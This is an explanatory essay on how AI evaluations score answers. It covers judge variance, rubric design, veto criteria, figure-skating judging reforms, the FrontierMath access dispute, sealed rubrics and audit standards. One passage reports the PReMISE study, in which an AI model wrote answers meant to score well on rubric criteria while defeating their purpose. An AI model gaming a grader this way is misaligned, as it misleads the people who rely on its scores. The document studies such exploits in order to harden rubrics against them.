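| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Model X, question 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Model X, question 2 | 6 | 4 |
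| Model Y, question 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Model Y, question 2 | 3 | 3 |

The average of all eight scores is 6. To measure the total variation, subtract 6 from each score, square the results and add them up, which gives 44. To find how much comes from the models, do the same with each model's average in place of its scores. X averages 7 and Y averages 5, so every score contributes 1² and the total is 8. The other shares follow in the same way:

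| Source | Averages | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 8 and 4 | 32 | 73% |
| Model | 7 and 5 | 8 | 18% |
| Judge | 6.5 and 5.5 | 2 | 4.5% |
| Judge A's extra generosity to X | What remains | 2 | 4.5% |

The judge accounts for only 4.5% of the variation, but X beats Y by 3 points with Judge A and by 1 point with Judge B. A judge affects the ranking by favouring one model over another, which appears in the last row. A judge's overall strictness doesn't affect the ranking if the same judge marks every model. The questions account for most of the variation, but their difficulty doesn't affect the ranking either, because every model answers the same ones.

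With real scores, some of these differences would appear by chance. For n answers and k judges, Lin allows for this as follows:

answer variance = (MSanswer − MSrest) ÷ k

judge variance = (MSjudge − MSrest) ÷ n

MS is the mean square, the sum of squares divided by its number of independent comparisons. MSrest measures the variation that neither the answers nor the judges explain.

Lin's 95.6% combines differences between models with differences between questions, since an "answer" is one model's response to one question. Much of it may be due only to some questions being harder than others. A further 4.3% came from judges disagreeing about particular answers, about twenty times the judges' own share. This disagreement did little harm in this study. Sonnet 5's answers scored 1.2 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Luna's when Luna was the judge, and 0.3 points higher when Sonnet was.

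In Epstein's study, the choice of judge explained 1.0% of the variation in the odds implied by the rulings, and the choice of method explained only 0.2%. But 59% of the variation had no identified source, and some of that came from the same judge ruling inconsistently. Because the judge's share can reveal so little, an evaluator should also report how often a judge contradicts itself and how much the gap between models depends on the judge.

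### Judges that don't follow their own criteria

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI judges' overall verdicts follow from their scores on separate criteria. The judges compared pairs of answers to questions from Arena-Hard Auto, a set of difficult questions drawn from Chatbot Arena. They rated correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then chose the better answer overall.

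The researchers looked for the formula that best predicted each judge's overall verdicts from its own five ratings. They included more complicated relationships, such as pairs of criteria that matter more in combination, but these accounted for only 2% to 4% of the variation in verdicts. The best formula still left 26% unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, it left 71% unexplained when the model reasoned before answering and up to 90% when it didn't.

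These models are old, and some of the unexplained variation may be legitimate. The judges were instructed to consider how much each criterion should matter for the type of question. A judge that did this well would weight the criteria differently for code and for poetry, so no single set of weights would describe its judgements. However, this seems unlikely to explain 90%. The pattern resembles that of the inconsistent experts in hiring, and a fixed rule would remove the inconsistency from the final score.

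A fixed rule for combining criterion ratings can't help if each rating mostly reflects the judge's overall impression. Feuer and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria. Some correlation is natural because good answers tend to be both correct and complete, but a judge's overall preference for an answer may also raise its rating on every criterion. Any set of weights would then give nearly the same result, and hiding the weights would achieve nothing. Having a fresh copy of the judge assess each criterion might reduce the problem. Feuer and colleagues found that rating the criteria one at a time changed the scores considerably but left the order of the models the same.

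Asking the judge to score each criterion before deciding doesn't improve accuracy much either. *PReMISE* had three AI judges predict which of two answers people had preferred, either right after reading the criteria or after scoring each criterion. Across seven sets of criteria, scoring first raised accuracy by an average of 1.2 percentage points for Qwen3-32B, the smallest judge, and lowered it by 0.6 for Kimi K2.5, the largest. The judge made the final decision in both versions, so combining the scores with a fixed formula might have been more or less accurate.

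The layout of the rubric can change the ratings before they enter any formula. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave five AI judges rubrics that described what each score from 1 to 5 meant. They reversed or shuffled the order of the descriptions, and replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals, without changing the criteria for a good answer.

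Shuffling the descriptions lowered the correlation between Qwen3-8B's scores and those of a stronger model from 0.66 to 0.51 on one set of questions. GPT-4o was less affected, and on another set the same change raised its correlation with human scores from 0.57 to 0.60. Li and colleagues recommend trying unconventional formats, such as listing the highest score first. But an evaluator who tries several formats should retest the best one on new answers, because it may have performed best partly by luck.

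Sample answers had a larger effect. When the rubric included an answer labelled with a score from 1 to 4, three of the judges tended to give scores close to that score. Accuracy was highest when the sample answer had full marks, which fits Lin's finding that judges need the official answer most.

Yes-or-no criteria avoid some of these problems because they have no scale to reverse or relabel, but they discard information.

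### What a weighted sum leaves out

Suppose a grader checks an answer against ten pass-or-fail criteria, each for whether it explains a particular risk. Model X's answer explains every risk just well enough to pass, and Model Y's falls just short every time. X scores 100% and Y scores 0%, although their answers are almost equally good. A third model's answer explains every risk very well and also scores 100%, so it appears no better than X's.

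Allowing partial credit fixes this but gives judges more to disagree about. In Lin's study, judges differed by an average of 2% of full marks on questions with a single yes-or-no criterion, and by about 9% on questions with more levels or more criteria. Some of the closer agreement on yes-or-no questions arises by chance, because two judges choosing between only two marks will often pick the same one. One compromise is to use three levels, as doctors do with the Apgar score, which rates a newborn 0, 1 or 2 on five signs such as heart rate and breathing. Another is to split a criterion into parts, for example one point for naming the risk and another for explaining how to avoid it.

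A weighted sum also counts each criterion independently of the others. A program's automated tests are nearly worthless if the program does the wrong job, but the sum awards them the same points as it would if the program did the right one. The evaluator can fix this by giving credit for the tests only if the program meets its main requirement.

This only works for combinations that the evaluator thinks of in advance. A computer can also learn the scoring rule from examples. *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024) had a language model answer nine questions about each conversation between a person and an AI assistant, covering qualities such as naturalness, conciseness and citations. It then trained a small neural network to predict from the answers the satisfaction rating a particular human judge would give. The predictions were typically off by less than half a point on a scale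 from 1 to 4, about half the error of the language model without this training.

The network resembles the formulas that imitate hiring experts, except that it can also learn how criteria interact and how individual judges differ. However, it is less transparent. Anyone can check a weighted sum by hand, but few readers could tell whether a neural network had learned something sensible. A rule that learns from people's ratings also learns their mistakes, so if confident but false answers satisfy users, the network will reward those answers too.

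No rule can reward or penalize something that the judge never recorded. Unlike a judge giving an overall score, a judge limited to the listed criteria can't take into account an original idea, or an insult, that the rubric's writers didn't anticipate. Adding a box for serious problems that the rubric doesn't cover would let the judge report them to a person without directly changing the score.

Epstein suggests dividing the score instead. A program scores everything it can check, a judge scores the rest, and the evaluator publishes the percentage of the total score that comes from the judge. If that is 15%, a different judge can change a model's score by at most 15 points out of 100. This could still change the order of models with similar scores, but readers would know how much of the score depends on opinion.

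### A veto for fatal mistakes

The most serious failure of a weighted sum is that small merits can make up for a fatal mistake. Suppose two AI models explain how to give a child a fever medicine:

| Criterion | Points | Answer P | Answer Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct dose | 30 | No, ten times too much | Yes |
| Explains how to measure it | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains when to call a doctor | 20 | Yes | No |
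| Warns about other medicines with the same ingredient | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Uses plain language | 15 | Yes | No |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 65 |

Answer P wins, although following it could kill the child. No sensible doctor giving an overall judgement would prefer it.

A veto criterion repairs this. The score becomes:

S = v × Σ wₖxₖ

Here v is 0 if the answer makes a fatal mistake and 1 if it doesn't. P now scores 0 and Q still scores 65. If zero seems too harsh, the evaluator could cap the score of any answer with a fatal mistake at, say, 20.

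Giving the dose more points would also work in this example. It would need more than half the total to outweigh everything else combined. Only one criterion can have more than half, so this method fails when there are two or more fatal mistakes to guard against.

Vetoes make a judge's errors more damaging. A judge who wrongly marks Q's dose as incorrect would take 30 points off its score under the weighted sum and all 65 under the veto. The risk grows with the number of vetoes. If a rubric has ten and the judge wrongly applies each one 2% of the time, about 18% of sound answers will score zero. A biased judge could also reduce a competitor's score to zero with one false verdict. Evaluators should therefore reserve vetoes for fatal mistakes and have a second judge check each veto, along with a sample of the answers that passed.

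*PReMISE* offers some indirect evidence that rules of this kind make scores harder to game. It used an AI model to write answers designed to score well on a criterion while defeating its purpose. It then revised the criteria with standard repairs, including score caps and rules that stop strengths from making up for certain weaknesses. The share of these answers that both scored highly and were labelled as exploits by a second AI system fell from 46% to 36%. A majority of human reviewers agreed with 73% of the second system's exploit labels. Agreement between judges hardly changed. *PReMISE* applied several other repairs at the same time, so it isn't clear how much the caps contributed.

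### Agreement is not accuracy

Most of these studies measure agreement, although judges who agree can share the same mistakes. *PReMISE* compared criteria from several sources on how well three AI judges agreed, using a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and on how often exploiting answers succeeded:

| Source of the criteria | Agreement between judges | Successful exploits |
|---|---|---|
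| AgentEval | 0.58 | 33% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 52% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 30% |

Judges agreed about equally well when using the first two sets of criteria, but one set was much easier to exploit than the other. The set with the least agreement was the hardest to exploit, although its criteria were so specialised that they applied to only about 3% of questions.

A badly chosen criterion can even increase agreement. In *NoeVera*, Guha Neogi, Mastorakis and colleagues (2026) built a test for AI research assistants. Two AI judges from different model families scored each answer without knowing which system wrote it, a third grader settled large disagreements, and people checked a sample. But when the researchers reviewed the rubric, they removed six criteria that rewarded an assistant for using a tool, whether or not it used the evidence correctly. Judges could have agreed that the assistant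 used the tool, so their agreement would not have revealed the problem. The researchers found it by reading the criteria.

A fair comparison of separated scores with overall judgements would need answers of known quality. Experts could plant mistakes of varying severity in copies of sound answers. The same judge would then give each answer an overall score and, in a separate session, a verdict on each criterion. A program would combine these verdicts by a rule fixed beforehand. The more accurate method would more often rank a sound answer above its damaged copy. Some of the mistakes should fall outside the criteria, because otherwise the test would favour separated scoring.

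## Does secrecy make biased evaluators harder to catch?

Guha Neogi and colleagues found the faulty criteria in their rubric by reading them. Outsiders can't do that when an evaluator keeps its rubric secret, and they can't look for a biased judge when the evaluator also keeps individual verdicts secret. Figure skating officials hid judges' individual marks from the public for fourteen seasons, hoping to make the judges more honest.

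### How figure skating hid its judges

Until 2002, each figure skating judge gave every performance two marks out of 6.0, one for technical merit and one for artistic impression, and ranked the skaters by the total. A skater ranked first by five of the nine judges won, even if the other four ranked that skater last. This protected skaters from one or two biased judges, but five judges who made a deal could decide the result.

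At the 1998 Olympics, a judge taped a Ukrainian colleague saying how he planned to rank the skaters. In 2002, five judges allegedly agreed beforehand to put a Russian pair first. Most observers thought a Canadian pair had skated better. The French judge said her national federation had pressed her to support the Russians in exchange for a vote for a French couple in ice dancing, but she later took this back.

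The International Skating Union (ISU), which governs the sport, responded in two steps. From the 2002–03 season it stopped revealing which judge had given which mark. It also enlarged the judging panels and began leaving out some judges' marks at random, so that a group planning to fix a result couldn't be sure its votes would count. In 2003–04 it introduced a new scoring system at Grand Prix events, and a season later it extended the system to all the others. The new system divides the work:

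- A technical panel identifies the jumps, spins and other elements in the programme, each of which has a fixed number of points for difficulty. Skaters lose points for obvious faults such as falls.
- The judges grade how well the skater performed each element, from −3 to +3, and mark up to five overall qualities, such as choreography, from 0 to 10.
- A computer converts the grades into points, takes a trimmed average across the judges and adds everything up.

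The ISU defended anonymous judging much as people defend the secret ballot. A judge who promises a vote can break the promise without anyone finding out, so there is less reason to buy the vote. But anonymity also stops outsiders from seeing which judges favour their own country.

### Did favouritism fall?

Before the reform, researchers could compare a judge's marks for a compatriot with the rest of the panel's, as Krumer and colleagues did in halfpipe. The economist Eric Zitzewitz (2012), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, found a way to measure favouritism without knowing who gave which mark. He compared the scores that the same skater received with and without a compatriot on the panel:

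score = b × (1 with a compatriot judge, 0 without) + skater's usual level + leniency of the round + chance

Here b is the number of points that a compatriot judge adds to a skater's score. It includes any bias the compatriot has and any votes that other judges trade with the compatriot. The older comparison misses the traded votes because it treats the other judges as the neutral standard. Before the reform, the seven other judges on a panel of eight each raised a skater's marks by about a third as much as the compatriot did, so together they supplied about 70% of the advantage.

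| Seasons | Judging system | Events | Performances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–01 and 2001–02 | Old marks, named judges | 16 | 2,976 |
| 2002–03 and 2003–04 | Old marks, anonymous judges | 23 | 3,678 |
| 2003–04 to 2008–09 | New system, anonymous judges | 107 | 15,159 |

The advantage of having a compatriot judge was about 20% larger in the second period than in the first, but the increase was not statistically significant, as Zitzewitz acknowledges in the paper. His 2014 popular article, *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right*, repeats the 20% figure without this caveat and presents it as a sign that transparency works better. Science News' *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity* mentions the caveat, but under a subheading that says the reforms "actually increased favoritism and dirty deals". The data give no sign that anonymity reduced favouritism, which was its purpose, but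 they don't establish that anonymity increased it.

The comparison with the third period depends on what favouritism is measured against. Favouritism grew in the technical grades and stayed about the same in the artistic ones when measured against the differences between skaters in a round. It shrank slightly when measured against how much judges disagreed about a single performance, because judges disagreed more under the new system.

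The effect of anonymity is also hard to separate from the effects of the other changes. The average panel grew from 8.4 to 11.1 judges between the first two periods, which Zitzewitz says should have diluted one judge's favouritism by about 6%. Larger panels and random omission both reduce the reward for cheating, so it is more disappointing for the ISU that favouritism did not fall. But the scandal itself may have changed how judges behaved, and the ISU changed the rules for all its events at once, which left no comparison group.

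According to Sportcal, when the ISU adopted the new system in 2004, it planned to keep judges' names beside their marks at Junior Grand Prix events so that it could compare named and anonymous judging. Zitzewitz found less favouritism at junior events, but he treated those events as anonymous, and judges may also care less about junior medals.

Dividing the work seems to have been more successful than hiding the judges. Skaters gained no measurable advantage when a compatriot led the technical panel. About half of the variation in total scores now comes from difficulty points and deductions, which a single judge can't change. But the technical panel's decisions are more objective than the judges' grades, and several people make them together, so the panel's apparent impartiality may not depend on the division of work.

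A more basic limit of Zitzewitz's method is that it shows scores are higher when a compatriot is on the panel, but not which scores are right. A compatriot judge might be correcting a bias against the skater. Different national tastes in skating could also explain part of the effect, but they don't explain why skaters scored higher when a compatriot was judging another discipline at the same event. That advantage was about a quarter as large as the one from a compatriot on the skater's own panel, and it suggests that judges were still trading votes.

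### When the names came back

In 2014 the ISU's congress rejected a proposal to end anonymity, as Associated Press' *ISU rejects proposals to amend age limits* (2014) reported. Two years later it voted to end it. Associated Press' *Jan Dijkema elected president of International Skating Union* notes that the outgoing president opposed the change because he feared collusion would return.

Journalists could check individual judges once judges' names were published again from the 2016–17 season. BuzzFeed News' *Top-Level Figure Skating Judges Consistently Favor Skaters From Their Home Countries* covered more than 1,600 performances in which a judge marked a compatriot. On average, the judge's score was 3.4 points higher than the rest of the panel's. Of more than 200 judges, 27 favoured compatriots so consistently that the odds of it happening by chance were below 1 in 100,000. Sixteen of those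 27 were about to judge at the 2018 Winter Olympics. At one event in 2016, a Russian skater finished fourth by 0.20 points and would have come fifth if the Russian judge had given the average of the other judges' marks.

Publishing the judges' names didn't end favouritism, but it let outsiders identify the judges responsible. BuzzFeed News has no comparable figure for the anonymous years, so its analysis can't show whether favouritism fell.

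The ISU had promised to monitor judges itself while their names were secret. Its system flags marks that are far from the panel's average in a single performance. BuzzFeed News rebuilt the system from public documents and found that it would have flagged barely 1% of the technical marks and even fewer of the artistic ones. Small but regular favouritism doesn't show up in single marks. Zitzewitz cites his earlier finding that judges ranked compatriots higher than other judges did, by 0.45 standard deviations of the panel's usual disagreement. An analyst can detect a bias that small from 20 to 25 performances, but only by knowing which marks came from the same judge.

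Public scrutiny may eventually have had some effect. Dumoulin and Mercier mention in *Accuracy and National Bias of Figure Skating Judges* that the ISU suspended two Chinese judges on suspicion of favouring Chinese skaters at the 2018 Olympics. The ISU says that at its June 2026 congress, an outside partner presented a data-driven analysis of judging.

### Hiding the contestant or hiding the judge

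Identity blinding and anonymous judging both withhold a name, but they have nearly opposite effects on bias. Removing a model's name takes away information that a biased judge could use. When the International Skating Union (ISU) made judging anonymous, judges could still see the skater, but outsiders lost the information they needed to catch a biased judge.

An AI evaluator can hide a model's identity from the judge and still publish every verdict with the judge's name. AI judges don't need anonymity, but human experts may have good reasons for it, for example if they hope to work for the developer one day. The evaluator could then give each expert a permanent code, such as "Judge 7", and publish which developers that expert has worked for. Outsiders could follow Judge 7 from test to test without learning who the expert is.

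Bias also depends on who chooses the judges. In skating, the national federations choose them, and Zitzewitz found that they tended to pick the most biased ones. Ski jumping's international federation picked the least biased. Ski jumping judges also lowered their marks slightly when a colleague favoured a compatriot, which cancelled the advantage. A developer that hires its own evaluator is in the position of a skating federation, because an evaluator that wants the next contract has a reason to be generous.

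### When the evaluator has customers

The public usually knows less about a private AI test than it did about an anonymous skating panel. Skating fans could watch the performance and see all the marks. In a private test, the evaluator may be the only one who sees the questions, answers and verdicts.

That is a bigger problem if the evaluator has a financial interest in the result. Scale AI, for example, runs leaderboards and also sells training data. A company that ranks its own customers may hesitate to publish a poor score for a large one. It can also advertise its data more easily if models trained on that data do well. This doesn't show that Scale AI has favoured anyone, but someone who suspected favouritism would need the company's help to investigate.

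Bias can arise even if the sales staff never speak to the evaluators. For example, a data company might employ lawyers to write sample answers for training, and those lawyers might like to begin with a short conclusion and end with a list of risks. Models trained on the samples will learn to do the same. If the same lawyers later judge a private test, they will probably prefer those models' answers and sincerely believe that they are using professional judgement. Hiding the models' names won't help, because the lawyers are responding to the style.

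The company could check for this by having lawyers who have never worked for it judge a sample of the same answers. If its customers' models lose their lead with the new judges, the first group of lawyers probably favoured a familiar style. Anyone could run this check on a public test, but a private evaluator has to arrange it and then decide whether to publish an embarrassing result.

### Who had seen FrontierMath?

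FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, most of them unpublished, from the research organisation Epoch AI. The mathematicians who wrote them signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to discuss the problems by email. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model and claimed that it scored about 25% on FrontierMath. A new version of the FrontierMath paper, released the same day, included an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support.

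*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that many of the mathematicians hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from naming its funder, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions, but said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them and that Epoch had a separate set of problems OpenAI had not seen.

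Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives the terms in more detail. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but not all of them had heard this.

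The terms are less reassuring than Besiroglu's first reply. OpenAI would see the holdout problems, though not their solutions, and Epoch was still finishing the set. A comment on the LessWrong post quotes Epoch's lead mathematician as saying that Epoch couldn't vouch for o3's score until it had tested the model on the holdout. He personally believed the score was genuine and that OpenAI had not trained on the problems. Nothing in the post or in Epoch's replies shows otherwise.

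OpenAI could have benefited without training on the problems. Commenters on the post pointed out that a developer that holds a test can run it on many experimental models and keep the changes that raise the score. A developer that receives only a score for each finished model learns much less. FrontierMath's secrecy therefore gave OpenAI an advantage over its competitors, who lacked access. The public thought that no developer had the problems, so nobody knew to allow for that advantage.

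Comparing OpenAI's scores with Epoch's own would not have shown whether OpenAI had misused its access, either. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that the two organisations' results may differ because OpenAI used a different set of problems, more computing power or better supporting software.

### Why evaluators still need secret tests

Epoch could have avoided the dispute by disclosing its funding while keeping the problems private. Publishing the problems would have let every developer train on them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping questions or answers private for this reason.

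To protect its problems, Epoch AI tested DeepSeek-V3.2 through another company's service instead of DeepSeek's own. That service failed so often that Epoch used only a random sample of 100 problems from the main set, which made the score less precise. Evaluators can rarely test proprietary models through another company's service.

Secrecy and outside checking are partly compatible. A developer must not see the questions before the test, but a reader who wants to check the evaluator can usually wait until afterwards. Several methods rely on this difference in timing.

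### Sealing the rubric

An evaluator can publish a cryptographic hash of its rubric before the test to prove later that it didn't change the rubric after seeing the results. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters. Changing one digit in the file gives a completely different string, and with a modern function nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. When the evaluator releases the rubric, anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the published one.

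The evaluator has to add a long random number to the file before hashing it, because otherwise a developer might guess the contents. For example, there are only 92,378 ways to give ten criteria weights that are multiples of 5 and add up to 100. A developer that knew the criteria and the file's layout could compute the hash for each combination in seconds and see which one matched. The random number creates far too many possible files to test this way.

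A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since it was hashed. The rubric may have been unfair from the start, the judge may have ignored it, or the evaluator may have shown it to a favoured developer. An evaluator could also seal five rubrics and later open the one that produced the ranking it wanted. To prevent this, it should record one hash for each test in a public register that it can't edit. In the FrontierMath case, a dated hash could have shown whether the holdout set was complete when OpenAI announced o3's score, but not who had read the problems.

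### Publishing questions that are no longer in use

Once an evaluator has replaced a question, it can publish the old one with its rubric, the models' answers and every verdict. Outsiders can then look for mistakes in the question, judge the answers themselves, and check whether a particular judge favoured one developer. If the evaluator sealed each question separately, it can open the retired ones without revealing the rest.

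Public samples give a little of this benefit. Epoch AI published 12 of the 350 problems in the first version of FrontierMath. One of the 12 contained an error, and several models had correctly solved the problem as written. In January 2026 Epoch also found faults in two of the hardest private problems and corrected the affected scores. Outsiders couldn't have found those faults, because they had never seen the problems.

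A sample of 12 questions is weak evidence that a whole test is sound. If 5% of the test's questions were faulty, 12 random ones would all be sound about 54% of the time. An evaluator who chooses which questions to publish may pick the best ones, so they should be chosen by public lottery. Even a large random release can't show who saw the questions while they were secret, and each published question has to be retired and replaced.

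### Letting an auditor see the records

An evaluator that can't publish its records can show them to an auditor. Epstein recommends having a person who did not write the rubric audit the judge's verdicts, but he has not tested the idea. He plans to have people review 40 cases without seeing the judge's verdicts.

Checking 40 rulings is enough for an auditor to expose a very bad judge. If the auditor disagrees with 4 of them, the judge's true rate of disputed rulings is probably between about 3% and 24%. Detecting favouritism requires checking far more rulings. To have a good chance of noticing that a judge makes mistakes on 10% of one developer's answers and 15% of another's, an auditor would need to check roughly 700 answers from each. The auditor also needs to know which rulings came from the same judge, or small biases will go unnoticed, as they did in skating.

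An auditor whom the evaluator hires and pays has some of the same weaknesses as an internal monitor. Zitzewitz argues that interested parties can easily influence a single internal monitor, whereas anyone can analyse public data, and competing analysts have a reason to report what they find. Giving two auditors with different clients the same records would help.

### Reporting how the judging worked

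Reporting standards require less access than an audit. Developers who follow *STREAM (ChemBio)* report who the graders were, how they worked, and how well they agreed. For an automatic grader, they report whether anyone compared it with human graders. If publishing a detail could help someone build a weapon, the developer can give it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report, so readers know that someone outside the company has seen it. The standard doesn't cover how good the test itself is.

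The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to use the same rubric and graders for every model. It also wants them to record any change they make to the rubric after seeing early answers, along with the reason for it and its effect on the results. A reader could then see that a change had helped one model, but not whether the evaluator intended that. The network's guidance doesn't cover how to build a test or interpret the results.

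Epstein proposes that each evaluation publish an "adjudication statement" with eight items:

1. how much freedom the judge had;
2. the exact judge and its settings;
3. the text of the rubric and the order of the questions;
4. how well different judges agreed;
5. how much of the score depends on the judge;
6. the results of any human audit;
7. how many verdicts each conclusion rests on;
8. how often the judge contradicts itself.

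Epstein admits in his statement that he did not record the exact versions or settings of his AI judges, so readers know that nobody can repeat the study exactly. An evaluator with a secret rubric couldn't fully complete the third item, but it could print the rubric's hash and the date when it will publish the text.

Neither Epstein's eight items nor STREAM's summary checklist covers who paid for the test or which developers had seen it. An evaluator could have answered every item about FrontierMath without mentioning OpenAI's access. A statement should therefore also name the funder and the owner of the questions, list everyone who has seen them and when, and disclose whether anyone can block publication. Readers would have to trust that the list was complete, but an evaluator caught leaving someone out could no longer call it a misunderstanding. Epoch AI already discloses some of this. In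 its notes on Grok 4, Epoch says that the model's developer, xAI, paid for the evaluation and provided computing credits, that Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement, and that it publishes all results, good or bad.
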